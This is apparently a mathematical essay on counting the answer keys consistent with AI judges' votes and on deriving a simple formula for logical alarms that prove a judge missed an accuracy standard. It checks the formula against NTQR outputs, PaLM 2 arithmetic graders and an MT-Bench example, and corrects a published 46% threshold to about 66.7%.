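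The same trick can keep track of scores. Return to the two judges who both labelled two items A and disagreed on a third, and let the exponents of s and t count the correct answers of judge 1 and judge 2. An AA item contributes st if it is truly A and 1 if it is truly B. The AB item contributes s or t, because one of the judges must be right. The product is

$$(1+st+s^2t^2)(s+t) = s+t+s^2t+st^2+s^3t^2+s^2t^3,$$

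with one term for each row of the table of six evaluations. When several evaluations give the judges the same scores, they merge into one term, whose coefficient counts them.

### A hard problem with easy cases

Statisticians call these tables contingency tables and their row and column sums margins. Dyer, Kannan and Mount proved in 1997 that counting the tables with given margins is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has when each proposed solution is easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Cryan and Dyer (2003) point out in *A polynomial-time algorithm to approximately count contingency tables* that the result holds even for tables with only two rows. Swapping the rows and columns of such a table gives a test with two labels and known key totals, which the polynomials above handle easily.

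The two facts are compatible because complexity theorists measure time against the length of the input. A margin of one billion takes only ten digits to write, but the matching polynomial has a billion and one coefficients, and doubling the number of digits squares the amount of work. The hardness proof therefore concerns tables with very large margins. A test of judges has one vote record for each item, so the data grow in proportion to Q, and an algorithm that takes $Q^2$ steps is usable.

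With two labels the work is very light. Multiplying by $1+y+\dots+y^n$ turns each coefficient into a running sum, which costs one addition and one subtraction to update. Even if 1,000 items all have different patterns, the whole calculation takes at most about two million such steps. More labels make it heavier, because the computer has to store one coefficient for every set of key totals, and there are

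$$\binom{Q+R-1}{R-1} = \frac{(Q+1)(Q+2)\cdots(Q+R-1)}{(R-1)!}$$

of those. For 1,000 items this is 1,001 with two labels, 501,501 with three and about 42 billion with five. Three-label tests of ordinary size are easy, whereas a five-label test with 1,000 items is out of reach for a simple program.

Approximate counting can handle larger tables. Cryan and Dyer's algorithm works for any fixed number of rows and reaches any chosen relative error, with high probability, in polynomial time. It counts the part of the table with small columns exactly, one column at a time, which is the same as the polynomial multiplication in different notation. Where the columns are large, it approximates the count by the volume of a polytope. *An approximation algorithm for counting contingency tables* (2008) allows both dimensions to grow but requires "smooth" margins, meaning that no total is very different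 from the others. Votes often fail this condition. For example, among the three graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic, one voting pattern occurred 121 times and another only once.

### How the count grows with the test

For one judge and two labels, the number of possible evaluations is a polynomial in the number of items:

$$\frac{(Q+1)(Q+2)(Q+3)}{6} = \frac{Q^3}{6} + Q^2 + \frac{11Q}{6} + 1.$$

This is an example of an Ehrhart polynomial. If a polytope's corners all have whole-number coordinates, the number of lattice points in a copy enlarged by a factor of k is a polynomial in k. Its degree is the polytope's dimension and its leading coefficient is the polytope's volume. The polytope here is the tetrahedron of evaluations for a one-item test, which has dimension 3 and volume 1/6. The tetrahedron for a test of Q items is the same shape enlarged by a factor of Q.

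Consistent sets follow the same rule. Suppose the votes with pattern counts 2, 1 and 2 came from a test k times as long, with each pattern k times as frequent. The number of consistent evaluations is then

$$(2k+1)^2(k+1) = 4k^3+8k^2+5k+1,$$

which gives 18 for k = 1 and 75 for k = 2. The 4 is the volume of the box with sides 2, 1 and 2.

An accuracy requirement can cut the polytope at a fractional point, and then a single polynomial in Q no longer counts the acceptable evaluations. Suppose a judge answers A on all Q items and must get at least half of them right. The number of acceptable evaluations is Q/2 + 1 when Q is even and (Q + 1)/2 when Q is odd. Such a formula, which cycles through several polynomials as Q increases, is a quasi-polynomial.

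### Barvinok's method

The polynomial products rely on the simple structure of the table. A user who adds other linear conditions, such as a limit on the errors two judges share, may need a method that works for any polytope. Counting lattice points is #P-hard in general, but Alexander Barvinok showed in 1994 that it takes only polynomial time when the dimension is fixed (Köppe 2013, *LattE integrale*). The time depends on the number of digits in the constraints, so the method can handle margins with twenty digits.

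The method starts by writing every lattice point as a term of a sum and then compresses the sum. *Closed-Form Decomposition for Simplicial Cones and PDBarv Algorithm for Lattice Point Counting* (2025) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 0 to 3. They could be the possible numbers of correct answers for a judge who answered A three times. Their sum is

$$1+z+z^2+z^3 = \frac{1}{1-z} + \frac{z^3}{1-z^{-1}}.$$

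The first fraction stands for all whole numbers from 0 upward and the second for all whole numbers from 3 downward. Representing the whole numbers from 0 to a million would still take only two fractions, with $z^{1000000}$ in place of $z^3$.

In higher dimensions, the corners of the polytope replace the ends of the segment. The edges that leave a corner, extended forever, span a cone. Michel Brion proved that the fractions for the cones at all the corners add up to the sum for the polytope. The remaining task is to find the fraction for each cone.

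De Loera, Hemmecke and colleagues (2004), in *Effective lattice point counting in rational convex polytopes*, describe how their program LattE, the first to implement the method, does this. It starts by using the equations to eliminate variables, which leaves a smaller problem with the same number of lattice points. It then divides each corner's cone into simplicial cones, which have exactly d edge directions in d dimensions. The *index* of such a cone is the absolute value of the determinant of its directions. If the index is 1, the cone is *unimodular*, and its fraction has a single term on top. Otherwise the program looks for a short whole-number vector w and puts it in place of each direction in turn. This gives up to d new cones, and a suitable w guarantees that each has index at most

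$$(\text{old index})^{(d-1)/d}.$$

Some of the new cones may stick out of the old one, so the program adds some and subtracts others. Repeating the step leaves only unimodular cones. In De Loera and colleagues' example, a cone in the plane with directions (2, 7) and (1, 0) has index 7. The first step yields cones of index 2 and 1. The second breaks up the cone of index 2, which leaves three unimodular cones, two added and one subtracted.

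Setting every variable to 1 would give the count, but it would also make the denominators zero. The program instead lets the variables approach 1 and adds the constant parts of the fractions, since the infinite parts cancel in the sum. De Loera and colleagues work this out for the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute 1/8, 31/8 and −1, for a total of 3. This triangle holds the key totals of a one-item test with three labels, and its three lattice points are the three possible answers.

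The exponent (d − 1)/d explains why the dimension matters so much. In two dimensions, each step reduces the index to its square root or less, but in eight dimensions the guaranteed reduction is small and each step can produce eight new cones. For random cones with small entries, De Loera and colleagues got an average of about 2.5 unimodular cones in two dimensions, 859 in five and 2.5 million in eight. The number of lattice points has little effect on the running time. On a 1 GHz computer, LattE took 20 seconds to count about 2.2 × 10³⁹ tables of size 3 × 3 × 3, a problem of dimension 8, but almost 24 hours to count the 17 lattice points of another eight-dimensional polytope, because its corners were complicated.

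The number of dimensions grows quickly with the number of judges. When the key totals are known, two judges with three labels can need 16 dimensions, and the 12 occupied patterns of NTQR's 20-item test need 22. In experiments for *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), LattE handled up to about 16 dimensions, but only 7 for hard random cases. Multiplying polynomials is therefore the better choice for the plain table of votes, unless there are few judges and the counts are enormous.

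LattE and the later barvinok library are both available to users. According to LattE integrale's *A User’s Guide*, LattE computes with exact whole numbers and fractions and rejects decimal input, so users must write an accuracy requirement of 80% as 4/5. The barvinok library also accepts constraints that contain symbols, so in principle it can leave the key totals as symbols and return one formula that covers all their possible values.

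*Polynomial-Time Lattice-Point Counting without Barvinok Decomposition* (Xin and Zhang, 2026) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for fixed dimension that doesn't build on Barvinok's decomposition, which all others had relied on for three decades. The algorithm works directly on the fractions, using averages over roots of equations such as $uz^s = 1$, and Xin and Zhang prove that the number of resulting terms is again polynomial in the number of digits. The guaranteed reduction at each step is weaker than Barvinok's, with exponent $1-1/d^2$ instead of $1-1/d$. The motivation is partly practical, since Barvinok's algorithm performs worse than methods without a polynomial guarantee on problems such as counting magic squares. But the new result also assumes a fixed dimension, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with many judges.

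### Listing and sampling

To list the consistent evaluations at given key totals, a program can fill in the table one pattern at a time, never using more of a label than the key has left. It cannot get stuck, because a table exists whenever the row sums and the column sums have the same total, as Cryan and Dyer recall, and the unfilled part still meets that condition after every step. The running time therefore depends almost entirely on the number of evaluations to list. At a million evaluations per second, listing all 70,858,800 consistent evaluations of the 20-item test would take 71 seconds. Listing the possible evaluations at (6, 8, 6) alone would take more than 400,000 years, and even the smallest consistent set for the 100-item test, with 10⁵¹ members, is far too large to list.

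NTQR has generators for both sets, with a warning to use them carefully because even reasonably sized tests can produce huge lists. It also draws evaluations at random. Sampling from the possible set is easy because the items with each true label can be spread over the patterns independently. Sampling from the consistent set is harder because the columns must also add up to the observed pattern counts.

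Filling the columns one after another, with equal chances at each step, gives a biased sample. Suppose one pattern occurred twice, another occurred once, and the key has one A, one B and one C. There are three evaluations, one for each possible true label of the item whose pattern occurred once. If the program first places the A item in either pattern with probability ½, it draws the evaluation that labels this item A half the time, and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Weighting each choice by the number of ways to complete the table removes the bias. In this example, the weights are one for the pattern that occurred once and two for the other. The polynomials give these numbers, so they can be used to draw exactly uniform samples as well as to count.

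*Exact Enumeration and Sampling of Matrices with Specified Margins* (2011) combines exact counting and sampling in this way for much larger tables. Its algorithm took 118 minutes to count the 100 × 100 tables with certain small margins, and the count has 483 digits. The algorithm is much less efficient than LattE on small tables with large margins. Vote tables usually resemble the 100 × 100 tables, with many rows and small counts.

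When exact weights take too long to compute, a random walk can move from table to table. The simplest move picks two patterns and two labels, adds 1 to two opposite corners of the resulting rectangle and subtracts 1 from the other two, which leaves every total unchanged. A walk with such small steps can take a long time to explore a large set. *Random sampling of partitions and contingency tables* (Diaconis and Howes, 2025) uses a different walk, the Burnside process, which can change the whole table in one step. The time per step grows only with the square of the logarithm of the table's total. Ten million steps on a 4 × 4 table of 592 people took about an hour on a personal computer. However, it is mostly an open question how many steps the walk needs before its samples are close to uniform.

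In *SAT-sampling for statistical significance testing in sparse contingency tables*, Scharpfenecker and Windisch (2025) write each table entry in binary and express the sums as a true-or-false formula. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one table, so standard solvers can list all the tables in small cases. For sampling, a nearly uniform sampler was too slow even on small problems, and a faster one was too biased to use alone. They therefore combine the solver's draws with a random walk that corrects the bias.

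If a sample contains even one evaluation in which every judge meets the accuracy requirement, then the judges might all meet it. An alarm requires proof that the set contains no such evaluation, and a million draws that fail to find one cannot prove this for a set with 10⁵¹ members.

### Checking the software

If a generator skipped the only acceptable evaluation, an alarm that relied on the generator would go off without cause. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore tests that every evaluation NTQR returns obeys the equations, that none is missing, that random draws are uniform, and that repeated runs of the sampler agree.

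Checking the first property takes only addition. To test completeness, Corrada-Emmanuel checks that the generator finds 1 evaluation for the 100-item test when all the items share a true label, and 67 when all but one do. The polynomials also give exact counts at other key totals, although the documentation cites the lack of a closed formula there as the reason for relying on such cases. A stricter check would be that the generator returns 1,866,675 different evaluations for the 20-item test at (6, 8, 6).

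A sampler that could reach only half of the consistent evaluations would also have passed the uniformity test. Corrada-Emmanuel drew 20,000 evaluations at key totals where 97 items share one label and three other labels have one item each. A chi-squared test, which compares how often each evaluation came up with how often it should have, found no sign of bias. But the draws included 19,343 distinct evaluations, so nearly every evaluation drawn came up only once, and the test left out those that never came up.

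The number of distinct draws is better evidence. Each of the three odd items can belong to any of the 67 patterns, subject to the pattern counts, so the set has between 287,430 and 300,763 members. A uniform sampler should produce about 19,320 to 19,350 distinct evaluations in 20,000 draws. The observed count of 19,343 is within that range, whereas a sampler confined to half the set would have produced about 18,700.

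To test the last property, Corrada-Emmanuel ran the sampler 100 times with each label correct for 20 items and compared the runs on a single summary number. The usual measure of disagreement between runs was 1.06 for runs of 10 draws and 1.02 for runs of 100, both below the customary limit of 1.1. Corrada-Emmanuel calls the verification "patchy" and keeps these tests out of the package.

### Why a share of evaluations is not a probability

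Counting or sampling evaluations can show what share of them give a judge at least 80% accuracy, but the votes do not justify treating that share as the probability that the judge is that accurate.

One reason is that evaluations stand for different numbers of answer keys. In the example with pattern counts 2, 1 and 2, there are five items and two labels, hence 2⁵ = 32 answer keys but only 18 evaluations. An evaluation in which both items of a pattern are truly A corresponds to one way of labelling those two items. If only one of them is truly A, there are two ways. In general an evaluation represents

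$$\prod_p \frac{n_p!}{\prod_\ell x_{p,\ell}!}$$

answer keys. Consider the statement that each of the two patterns with two items contains one truly A item. It holds in 2 of the 18 evaluations, or 11%, but in 8 of the 32 answer keys, or 25%.

The choice of weights can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Diaconis and Howes discuss a table of eye colour and hair colour for 592 people. When they weight every table that has the same row and column totals by the number of arrangements it represents, almost all the weight falls on tables with a far weaker link between the two traits than the one observed. When they count every table equally, about 15% of the tables show a link at least as strong as the one observed.

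Counting answer keys instead of evaluations doesn't produce a probability either, because nothing in the votes makes all keys equally likely. Under both ways of counting, each judge's average accuracy over the whole consistent set is exactly 1/R for R labels, whatever the votes. With three labels, rotating the true labels in any consistent evaluation, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, gives another consistent evaluation that represents equally many keys. Over the three rotations, each answer a judge gave is right exactly once, so the judge's average accuracy is one third.

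NTQR's random draws show the effect. In the 20-item simulation, each judge had between a 45% and a 90% chance of being right, depending on the label. But in the three randomly drawn evaluations displayed with correct counts, the judges get only 4 to 8 of the 20 items right, close to what guessing would achieve.

Adding an irrelevant judge also changes the shares. Suppose two judges both answer A on the same two items. There are three evaluations, and both judges are right on both items in one third of them. A third judge then tosses a coin for each item and happens to answer A on one and B on the other. The two items no longer have the same pattern, so there are now four evaluations, and the first two judges are right on both items in a quarter of them.

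## Proving a violation from response totals alone

An alarm should sound if there is no consistent evaluation in which every judge meets the accuracy specification. Checking this doesn't require counting the consistent evaluations or assigning them probabilities. If the user has only the response totals, the check takes a few divisions.

### Trying every key total

A per-label accuracy specification sets one standard τ, above 0 and at most 1, and requires every judge i to satisfy $c_{i,\ell} \ge \tau q_\ell$ on every label ℓ. If no item carries a label, the requirement for that label is 0 ≥ 0, which every judge meets. The specification is stricter than requiring accuracy τ over the whole test. On a test with 90 B items and 10 A items, a judge that always answers B is right 90% of the time but fails any per-label standard, because it gets none of the A items right.

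According to NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations*, a per-label standard suits classification, where a label means the same thing on every item and different kinds of mistakes have different consequences. In a multiple-choice exam, answer "b" means something different in every question, so only an overall grade makes sense. Comparisons of two chatbot answers fall in between, because "tie" always means the same thing but "the first answer is better" favours whichever model came first.

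The 2024 alarm of Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues checks whether every judge in a group could have scored more than 50% on each of two labels. For each possible number of truly A items, from 0 to Q, it computes how many correct answers each judge could have. The group fails at that number if any judge cannot exceed 50% on at least one label. The alarm sounds only if the group fails at every number.

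The three-item test from the beginning shows the whole calculation. Judge 1 answered A three times, and judge 2 answered A twice and B once. There are four possible key totals:

| Truly A, truly B | Judge 1: most it can have right | Judge 2: most it can have right |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 of 3 A | 2 of 3 A |
| 2, 1 | 2 of 2 A, 0 of 1 B | 2 of 2 A, 1 of 1 B |
| 1, 2 | 1 of 1 A, 0 of 2 B | 1 of 1 A, 1 of 2 B |
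| 0, 3 | 0 of 3 B | 1 of 3 B |

With a standard of 80%, at least one judge falls short in every row, so the alarm sounds. It doesn't sound at 60%, because both judges can meet that standard in the first row.

Failure at one key total does not prove a violation. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues illustrate their method with a 100-item test on which one judge answers A 60 times and another answers A 20 times. If 60 items are truly A, the second judge has at most a third of them right, so the pair fails the requirement that both judges exceed 50% on each label. But if only 30 items are truly A, the pair can pass. The first judge could have all 30 A items and 40 of the 70 B items (57%) right, and the second could have 20 of the 30 A items and all the B items right. The pair can pass at 19 of the 101 possible key totals, so the alarm does not trigger.

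### Why a sounding alarm is right

Suppose every judge met the standard. The procedure tries every possible set of totals for the answer key, including the true one. The true totals must allow all the judges to have met the standard, because they did, so the alarm does not sound. Therefore, if the alarm sounds, at least one judge missed the standard.

This argument requires only that an answer key exists and that someone counted the responses correctly. It holds for any number of items, even if the judges copy one another or the items are unusually hard. Using totals instead of the full votes can only enlarge the consistent set, so some violations go unnoticed, but no extra alarms result.

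As in the three-item test, the proof does not identify which judge is at fault. This is true for any set of votes, because each judge would have a perfect score if its own answers were the key.

### A shortcut

With several labels there can be millions of key totals, but there is no need to try them one by one.

The first step is to show that a judge can reach its upper limit on every label at once. A judge with response totals $n_\ell$ has at most $\min(n_\ell, q_\ell)$ correct answers on label $\ell$, because it cannot be correct on $\ell$ more often than it answered $\ell$ or than $\ell$ appears in the key. These limits are not obviously compatible, since a correct answer on one label might force a mistake on another.

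To see that they are, put $\min(n_\ell, q_\ell)$ on the diagonal of the judge's table of answers against true labels. For each label, this uses up either all of the judge's answers or all of the key's items. The answers left over therefore belong to labels that have no items left, and the items left over belong to labels for which the judge has no answers left. The two leftovers are equally numerous, so they can fill the rest of the table in any order, and none of them lands on the diagonal. Take a judge who answered A 5 times, B 10 times and "tie" 10 times, and a key with 6 A items, 15 B items and 4 ties:

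| | Truly A | Truly B | Truly tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Answered B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Answered tie | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 4 | 25 |

The diagonal holds 5, 10 and 4, the largest values possible. The six remaining "tie" answers go to the one A item and the five B items that still need an answer.

With two labels, the equation for a single judge, $c_B = q_B - n_A + c_A$, gives the same result. More correct A answers mean more correct B answers, so both counts reach their maximum together.

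All the judges can also reach their limits on the same key. Response totals don't show which items a judge gave each label, so once we fix a key, we can arrange each judge's answers independently.

A set of key totals therefore passes if $\min(n_{i,\ell}, q_\ell) \ge \tau q_\ell$ for every judge and label. Since τ is at most 1, $q_\ell$ is never below $\tau q_\ell$, and only the judge's own total matters. The judge who used the label least has the hardest time. Let $m_\ell$ be the smallest of the totals $n_{i,\ell}$ over all judges. The key totals pass exactly when

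$$m_\ell \ge \tau q_\ell \quad \text{for every label } \ell.$$

In other words, label ℓ can have at most $\lfloor m_\ell/\tau \rfloor$ items, where the brackets mean rounding down. If these ceilings add up to Q or more, lowering some of them gives a passing set of key totals. If they add up to less, the test has more items than the labels can hold. The alarm therefore sounds exactly when

$$\sum_\ell \left\lfloor \frac{m_\ell}{\tau} \right\rfloor < Q.$$

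For the three-item test, the smallest response totals are 2 for A and 0 for B. At a required accuracy of 80%, the ceilings are 2 and 0, which add up to less than 3. At 60%, the ceiling for A rises to 3, and the alarm no longer goes off.

The formula also works with a separate standard $\tau_\ell$ for each label in place of τ, an option that Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 papers leave aside. If the user drops the requirement for even one label, no alarm is possible, because all the items could carry that label. This explains a finding in the 2025 work that no alarm can be set on a single label of a three-label test.

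Because the formula uses only the smallest total for each label, whenever the alarm sounds, some group of at most R judges, one for each label, is enough to trigger it. With two labels, checking every pair of judges is therefore enough. With three labels, checking only pairs can miss a violation. Suppose three judges label 12 items, and their totals for A, B and C are (0, 6, 6), (6, 0, 6) and (6, 6, 0). Any two of them could meet a standard of 50%, because both used the same label six times and that label could be correct for all 12 items. The three together cannot meet any standard above 0%, because each label has a judge who never used it.

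### How far apart the judges must be

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues leave open how much the judges have to disagree before the alarm sounds, and compare the problem to setting the sensitivity of a fire alarm. For response totals, the shortcut gives the answer. Without the rounding, the alarm sounds when τ exceeds $\sum_\ell m_\ell / Q$. Rounding down can only lower this limit, and not by much. The highest standard that all the judges could have met, τ*, satisfies

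$$\frac{\sum_\ell m_\ell}{Q+R-1} \;\le\; \tau^* \;\le\; \frac{\sum_\ell m_\ell}{Q}.$$

The lower bound holds because rounding down reduces each ceiling by less than one item, so it reduces R ceilings by less than R items in total.

For two judges, the upper bound has a familiar meaning. Let $f_{1,\ell}$ and $f_{2,\ell}$ be the shares of their answers that carry label ℓ. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is

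$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell |f_{1,\ell} - f_{2,\ell}|,$$

which is the smallest share of answers that one judge would have to change to match the other's label frequencies. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference, so adding up the smaller shares gives $1 - d$. Up to rounding, then, two judges can both meet the standard on every label as long as

$$\tau \le 1 - d.$$

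The alarm is certain to sound if the judges' label frequencies differ by more than a tenth of the answers for a 90% standard, or by about half for a 50% standard. Response totals can't prove a violation when two judges disagree on many items but still have similar label frequencies.

In the extreme case the frequencies are identical, as with the two judges who each chose A ten times and "tie" ten times but never agreed. The smallest totals then add up to Q, and even a standard of 100% doesn't trigger the alarm. This contradicts a remark in the NTQR documentation that one correct classifier out of three is enough to trigger it. Suppose a test has five A items and five B items, and one judge gets everything right while two others reverse every label. All three answer A five times and B five times, so the alarm doesn't go off, although two judges get every item wrong. The same documentation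 does warn that the alarm misses judges who are wrong in the same way.

A standard for the whole test is harder to refute. For given key totals, a judge is right on at most $\sum_\ell \min(n_\ell, q_\ell)$ items, which is Q minus the number of answers it would have to change to match the key totals. Let D be the number of answers that one judge would have to change to match the other's response totals. Changing judge 1's totals into the key's and then into judge 2's takes at least D changes, so at least one judge is D/2 or more away from the key. Key totals halfway between the two judges divide the distance evenly. The highest score that both could have is therefore

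$$Q - \lceil D/2 \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. As a share of the test this is about $1 - d/2$, so the label frequencies have to differ twice as much as for a per-label standard.

### Checking the formula against NTQR

The software applies a slightly different test. According to the documentation of NTQR, the user supplies a whole-number factor for each label, and a judge meets the specification if

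$$\text{factor} \times c_{i,\ell} - q_\ell > 0.$$

A factor of 2 means more than one half, and a factor of 3 means more than one third. An 80% threshold would require a factor of 5/4, which is not a whole number, and a factor of 1 would require more than 100%.

Because the inequality is strict, a judge with exactly half of a label's items right does not pass at factor 2. The ceiling for a label is then the largest whole number below $m_\ell/\tau$, which for a standard of one half is $2m_\ell - 1$. (If $m_\ell$ is 0, the ceiling is 0.)

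NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* prints the result at every key total for four pairs of judges on ten-item tests. The package calls this set of results a misalignment trace. All four examples use a factor of 2.

| Response totals of the two judges | Smallest totals | Ceilings | Sum of ceilings | Key totals that pass in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 of 11 |
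| (2, 8) and (3, 7) | 2, 7 | 3, 13 | 16 | 4 of 11 |
| (5, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 5) | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 3 | 11 | 3 of 66 |
| (5, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 3) | 4, 3, 2 | 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 18 of 66 |

Only the first pair has ceilings that add up to less than 10, and only it sets off the alarm. The shortcut also predicts which key totals pass. For the second pair, it allows at most three truly A items, and the totals that pass in the trace are exactly those with 0, 1, 2 or 3. For the third pair, the ceilings add up to 11, one more than the number of items in the test. Lowering any one of them by 1 gives one of the three passing sets, (2, 5, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 5, 2).

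The second pair also shows the effect of the strict inequality. If four items are truly A, the judge who answered A twice could have exactly half of them right. This would satisfy a standard of "at least 50%", but the trace marks it as a failure.

The traces depart from the documented rule in one case, when a label is missing from the key. The rule compares 2 × 0 − 0 with zero and should then reject the key totals. But the software accepts a key with no A items in the trace of the second pair, and several sets with a missing label in the trace of the fourth. It evidently allows missing labels, as the shortcut does, which is the sensible choice.

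If a trace is silent and the user has good reason to trust the judges, the passing key totals show how many items of each label the test can contain. In the second pair, both judges can exceed 50% on each label only if at most three of the ten items are truly A. NTQR describes this as turning the alarm into a measuring instrument for the answer key, though the measurement depends on the trust in the judges being justified.

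### Three graders of arithmetic

The language models that checked PaLM 2's arithmetic supply a real case in which response totals are enough. The response totals for A (incorrect) and B (correct) were (146, 135) for Claude Haiku, (27, 254) for Mistral Large and (234, 47) for GPT-4 Turbo. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues required more than 50% on each label and found that only one pair, Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo, failed at every key total. The shortcut agrees:

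| Pair | Smallest totals (A, B) | Sum of ceilings at "more than 50%" | Alarm | Highest standard both could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Mistral | 27, 135 | 53 + 269 = 322 | silent | 57.4% |
| Claude, GPT-4 Turbo | 146, 47 | 291 + 93 = 384 | silent | 68.5% |
| Mistral, GPT-4 Turbo | 27, 47 | 53 + 93 = 146 | sounds | 26.3% |

The third row is also a *certificate*, a short piece of arithmetic that lets anyone check the alarm. Mistral answered A only 27 times, so if it got more than half of the A items right, there are at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo answered B only 47 times, so if it got more than half of the B items right, there are at most 93 of those. That makes at most 146 items in total, but the test has 281. The alarm would sound at any standard above 26.3%, well below the 50% used here.

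According to the answer key, both models in this pair missed the 50% standard, Mistral on label A (11%) and GPT-4 Turbo on label B (48%). The alarm proves only that at least one of them did. If the user had set the standard at 30%, only Mistral would have missed it, but the alarm would still have sounded.

The two pairs that raise no alarm each contain a model that failed. Claude and Mistral both pass only if the answer key has between 12 and 53 A items, far from the actual 237. Claude and GPT-4 Turbo both pass only if it has 188 or more, which includes the actual number. GPT-4 Turbo answered B 47 times and the test has 44 B items, so judging by its totals alone, it could have gotten every B item right.

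### The MT-Bench figure recomputed

The main example in Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 papers is a set of 25 MT-Bench comparisons. The team that built the benchmark chose A 5 times, B 10 times and tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and tie 3 times. For each of the 351 possible sets of answer-key totals, Corrada-Emmanuel calculates how well both judges could do on their worst label. Both papers conclude that an alarm would sound at any accuracy standard above 46%.

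The shortcut gives a much higher limit. The smallest totals for the three labels are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17. The team would have to change eight of its 25 answers to match GPT-4's label frequencies, so the total variation distance is 0.32 and the limit is 68% before rounding. At a standard of two thirds, the ceilings are 6, 15 and 4, which add up to 25, so one set of key totals still passes. Any higher standard lowers the first two ceilings to at most 5 and 14, and the sum drops to 23 or less. The alarm should therefore sound above 66.7% rather than above 46%.

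One answer key is enough to confirm this. The September 2025 paper counts how often each pair of verdicts occurred, and the key in the table below is consistent with all of those counts.

| Team's verdict, GPT-4's verdict | Items | Marked A | Marked B | Marked tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| tie, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| tie, B | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
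| tie, tie | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 6 | 15 | 4 |

Under this key, the team labels 5 of the 6 A items, 10 of the 15 B items and all 4 ties correctly. GPT-4 correctly labels 4 of the 6 A items, all 15 B items and 3 of the 4 ties. Both judges are at least two-thirds accurate on every label. The key assigns a label to every actual pair of verdicts, so even an alarm that uses the votes item by item could not justify the 46% figure.

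The October 2025 paper is slightly inconsistent about GPT-4's votes, but this doesn't change the conclusion. It prints totals of 4 for A and 3 for "tie", while its list of the 25 individual comparisons shows 5 and 2. With the listed votes, the smallest totals are 5, 10 and 2, which again add up to 17. The limit from response totals is still two thirds, now at the key totals (7, 15, 3). A key built on the listed pairs of verdicts gives both judges at least 60% on every label, which is lower but still well above 46%.

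The error matters because the method's main attraction is that it gives no false alarms. A user who required 60% and relied on the published figure would think the judges' failure was proved, although the votes allow a key under which both judges succeeded. The alarm's logic is still sound, since a correct check of all 351 key totals would have found (6, 15, 4). But the proof depends on correct arithmetic, and the shortcut helps because three divisions are much easier to check than 351 cases.

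As it happens, a 60% alarm would have been right about these judges. The key that Corrada-Emmanuel derived from the human experts' votes has 4 A items, 14 B items and 7 ties. The October list gives the following scores against it:

| Judge | Truly A | Truly B | Truly tie | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench team | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

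If the experts' key is correct, both judges miss a 50% standard, but the response totals alone don't prove it. Both judges could meet the standard under 48 of the 351 possible key totals. The experts' totals are not among the 48, because GPT-4 called only three comparisons ties (two by the list) and so cannot have found half of the seven ties in that key. But a user without the key cannot rule out those 48.

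A whole-test standard would have been even less revealing. The judges' totals differed by eight answers, so both judges could have given as many as 25 − 4 = 21 correct verdicts (84%), for example with 5 A items, 14 B items and 6 ties. Totals alone could therefore have triggered an alarm only if the user had required more than 84% accuracy, although both judges were right about half the time by the experts' key.

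## Proving a violation from item-by-item votes

Response totals show how often each judge used each label, but not on which items. They therefore miss the contradiction between the two judges who each chose A ten times and "tie" ten times but never agreed. (Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with one judge choosing A and the other B. But neither judge ever chose B, so every disagreement must be between A and "tie".)

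Given the votes, at least one of these judges got at most ten of the 20 items right. The same limit of one half applies when the standard is set for each label, because the judges' accuracies on the items that truly carry a given label add up to at most 100%. An alarm that uses the item-by-item votes therefore sounds at any standard above 50%, but one that uses only the totals never sounds.

### One program for every answer key

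An alarm based on the full votes must check whether any evaluation that fits the votes lets every judge pass. This check is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. The unknowns are the non-negative counts $x_{p,\ell}$, and the row equations $\sum_\ell x_{p,\ell}=n_p$ make them match the votes.

The accuracy specification supplies the other conditions. A per-label standard τ requires

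$$\sum_{p\,:\,p_i=\ell} x_{p,\ell} \;\ge\; \tau \sum_p x_{p,\ell} \quad\text{for every judge } i \text{ and label } \ell.$$

A whole-test standard requires

$$\sum_p x_{p,p_i} \;\ge\; \tau Q \quad\text{for every judge } i,$$

where $x_{p,p_i}$ counts the items with pattern p whose true label is the one judge i gave. If no whole numbers meet all the conditions, the alarm sounds.

The sum on the right of the per-label condition is the key total $q_\ell$, so the key totals are variables in the program, and the condition is linear as long as τ is fixed. One program replaces the scan over all possible combinations of key totals, of which there are 351 for the MT-Bench comparisons and more than four million for a test with 100 items and five labels. To find the highest per-label standard that the judges could have met, the user has to run the program for several values of τ, because an unknown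 τ would multiply the unknown $q_\ell$ and the condition would no longer be linear. For a whole-test standard, the program can maximise τ directly.

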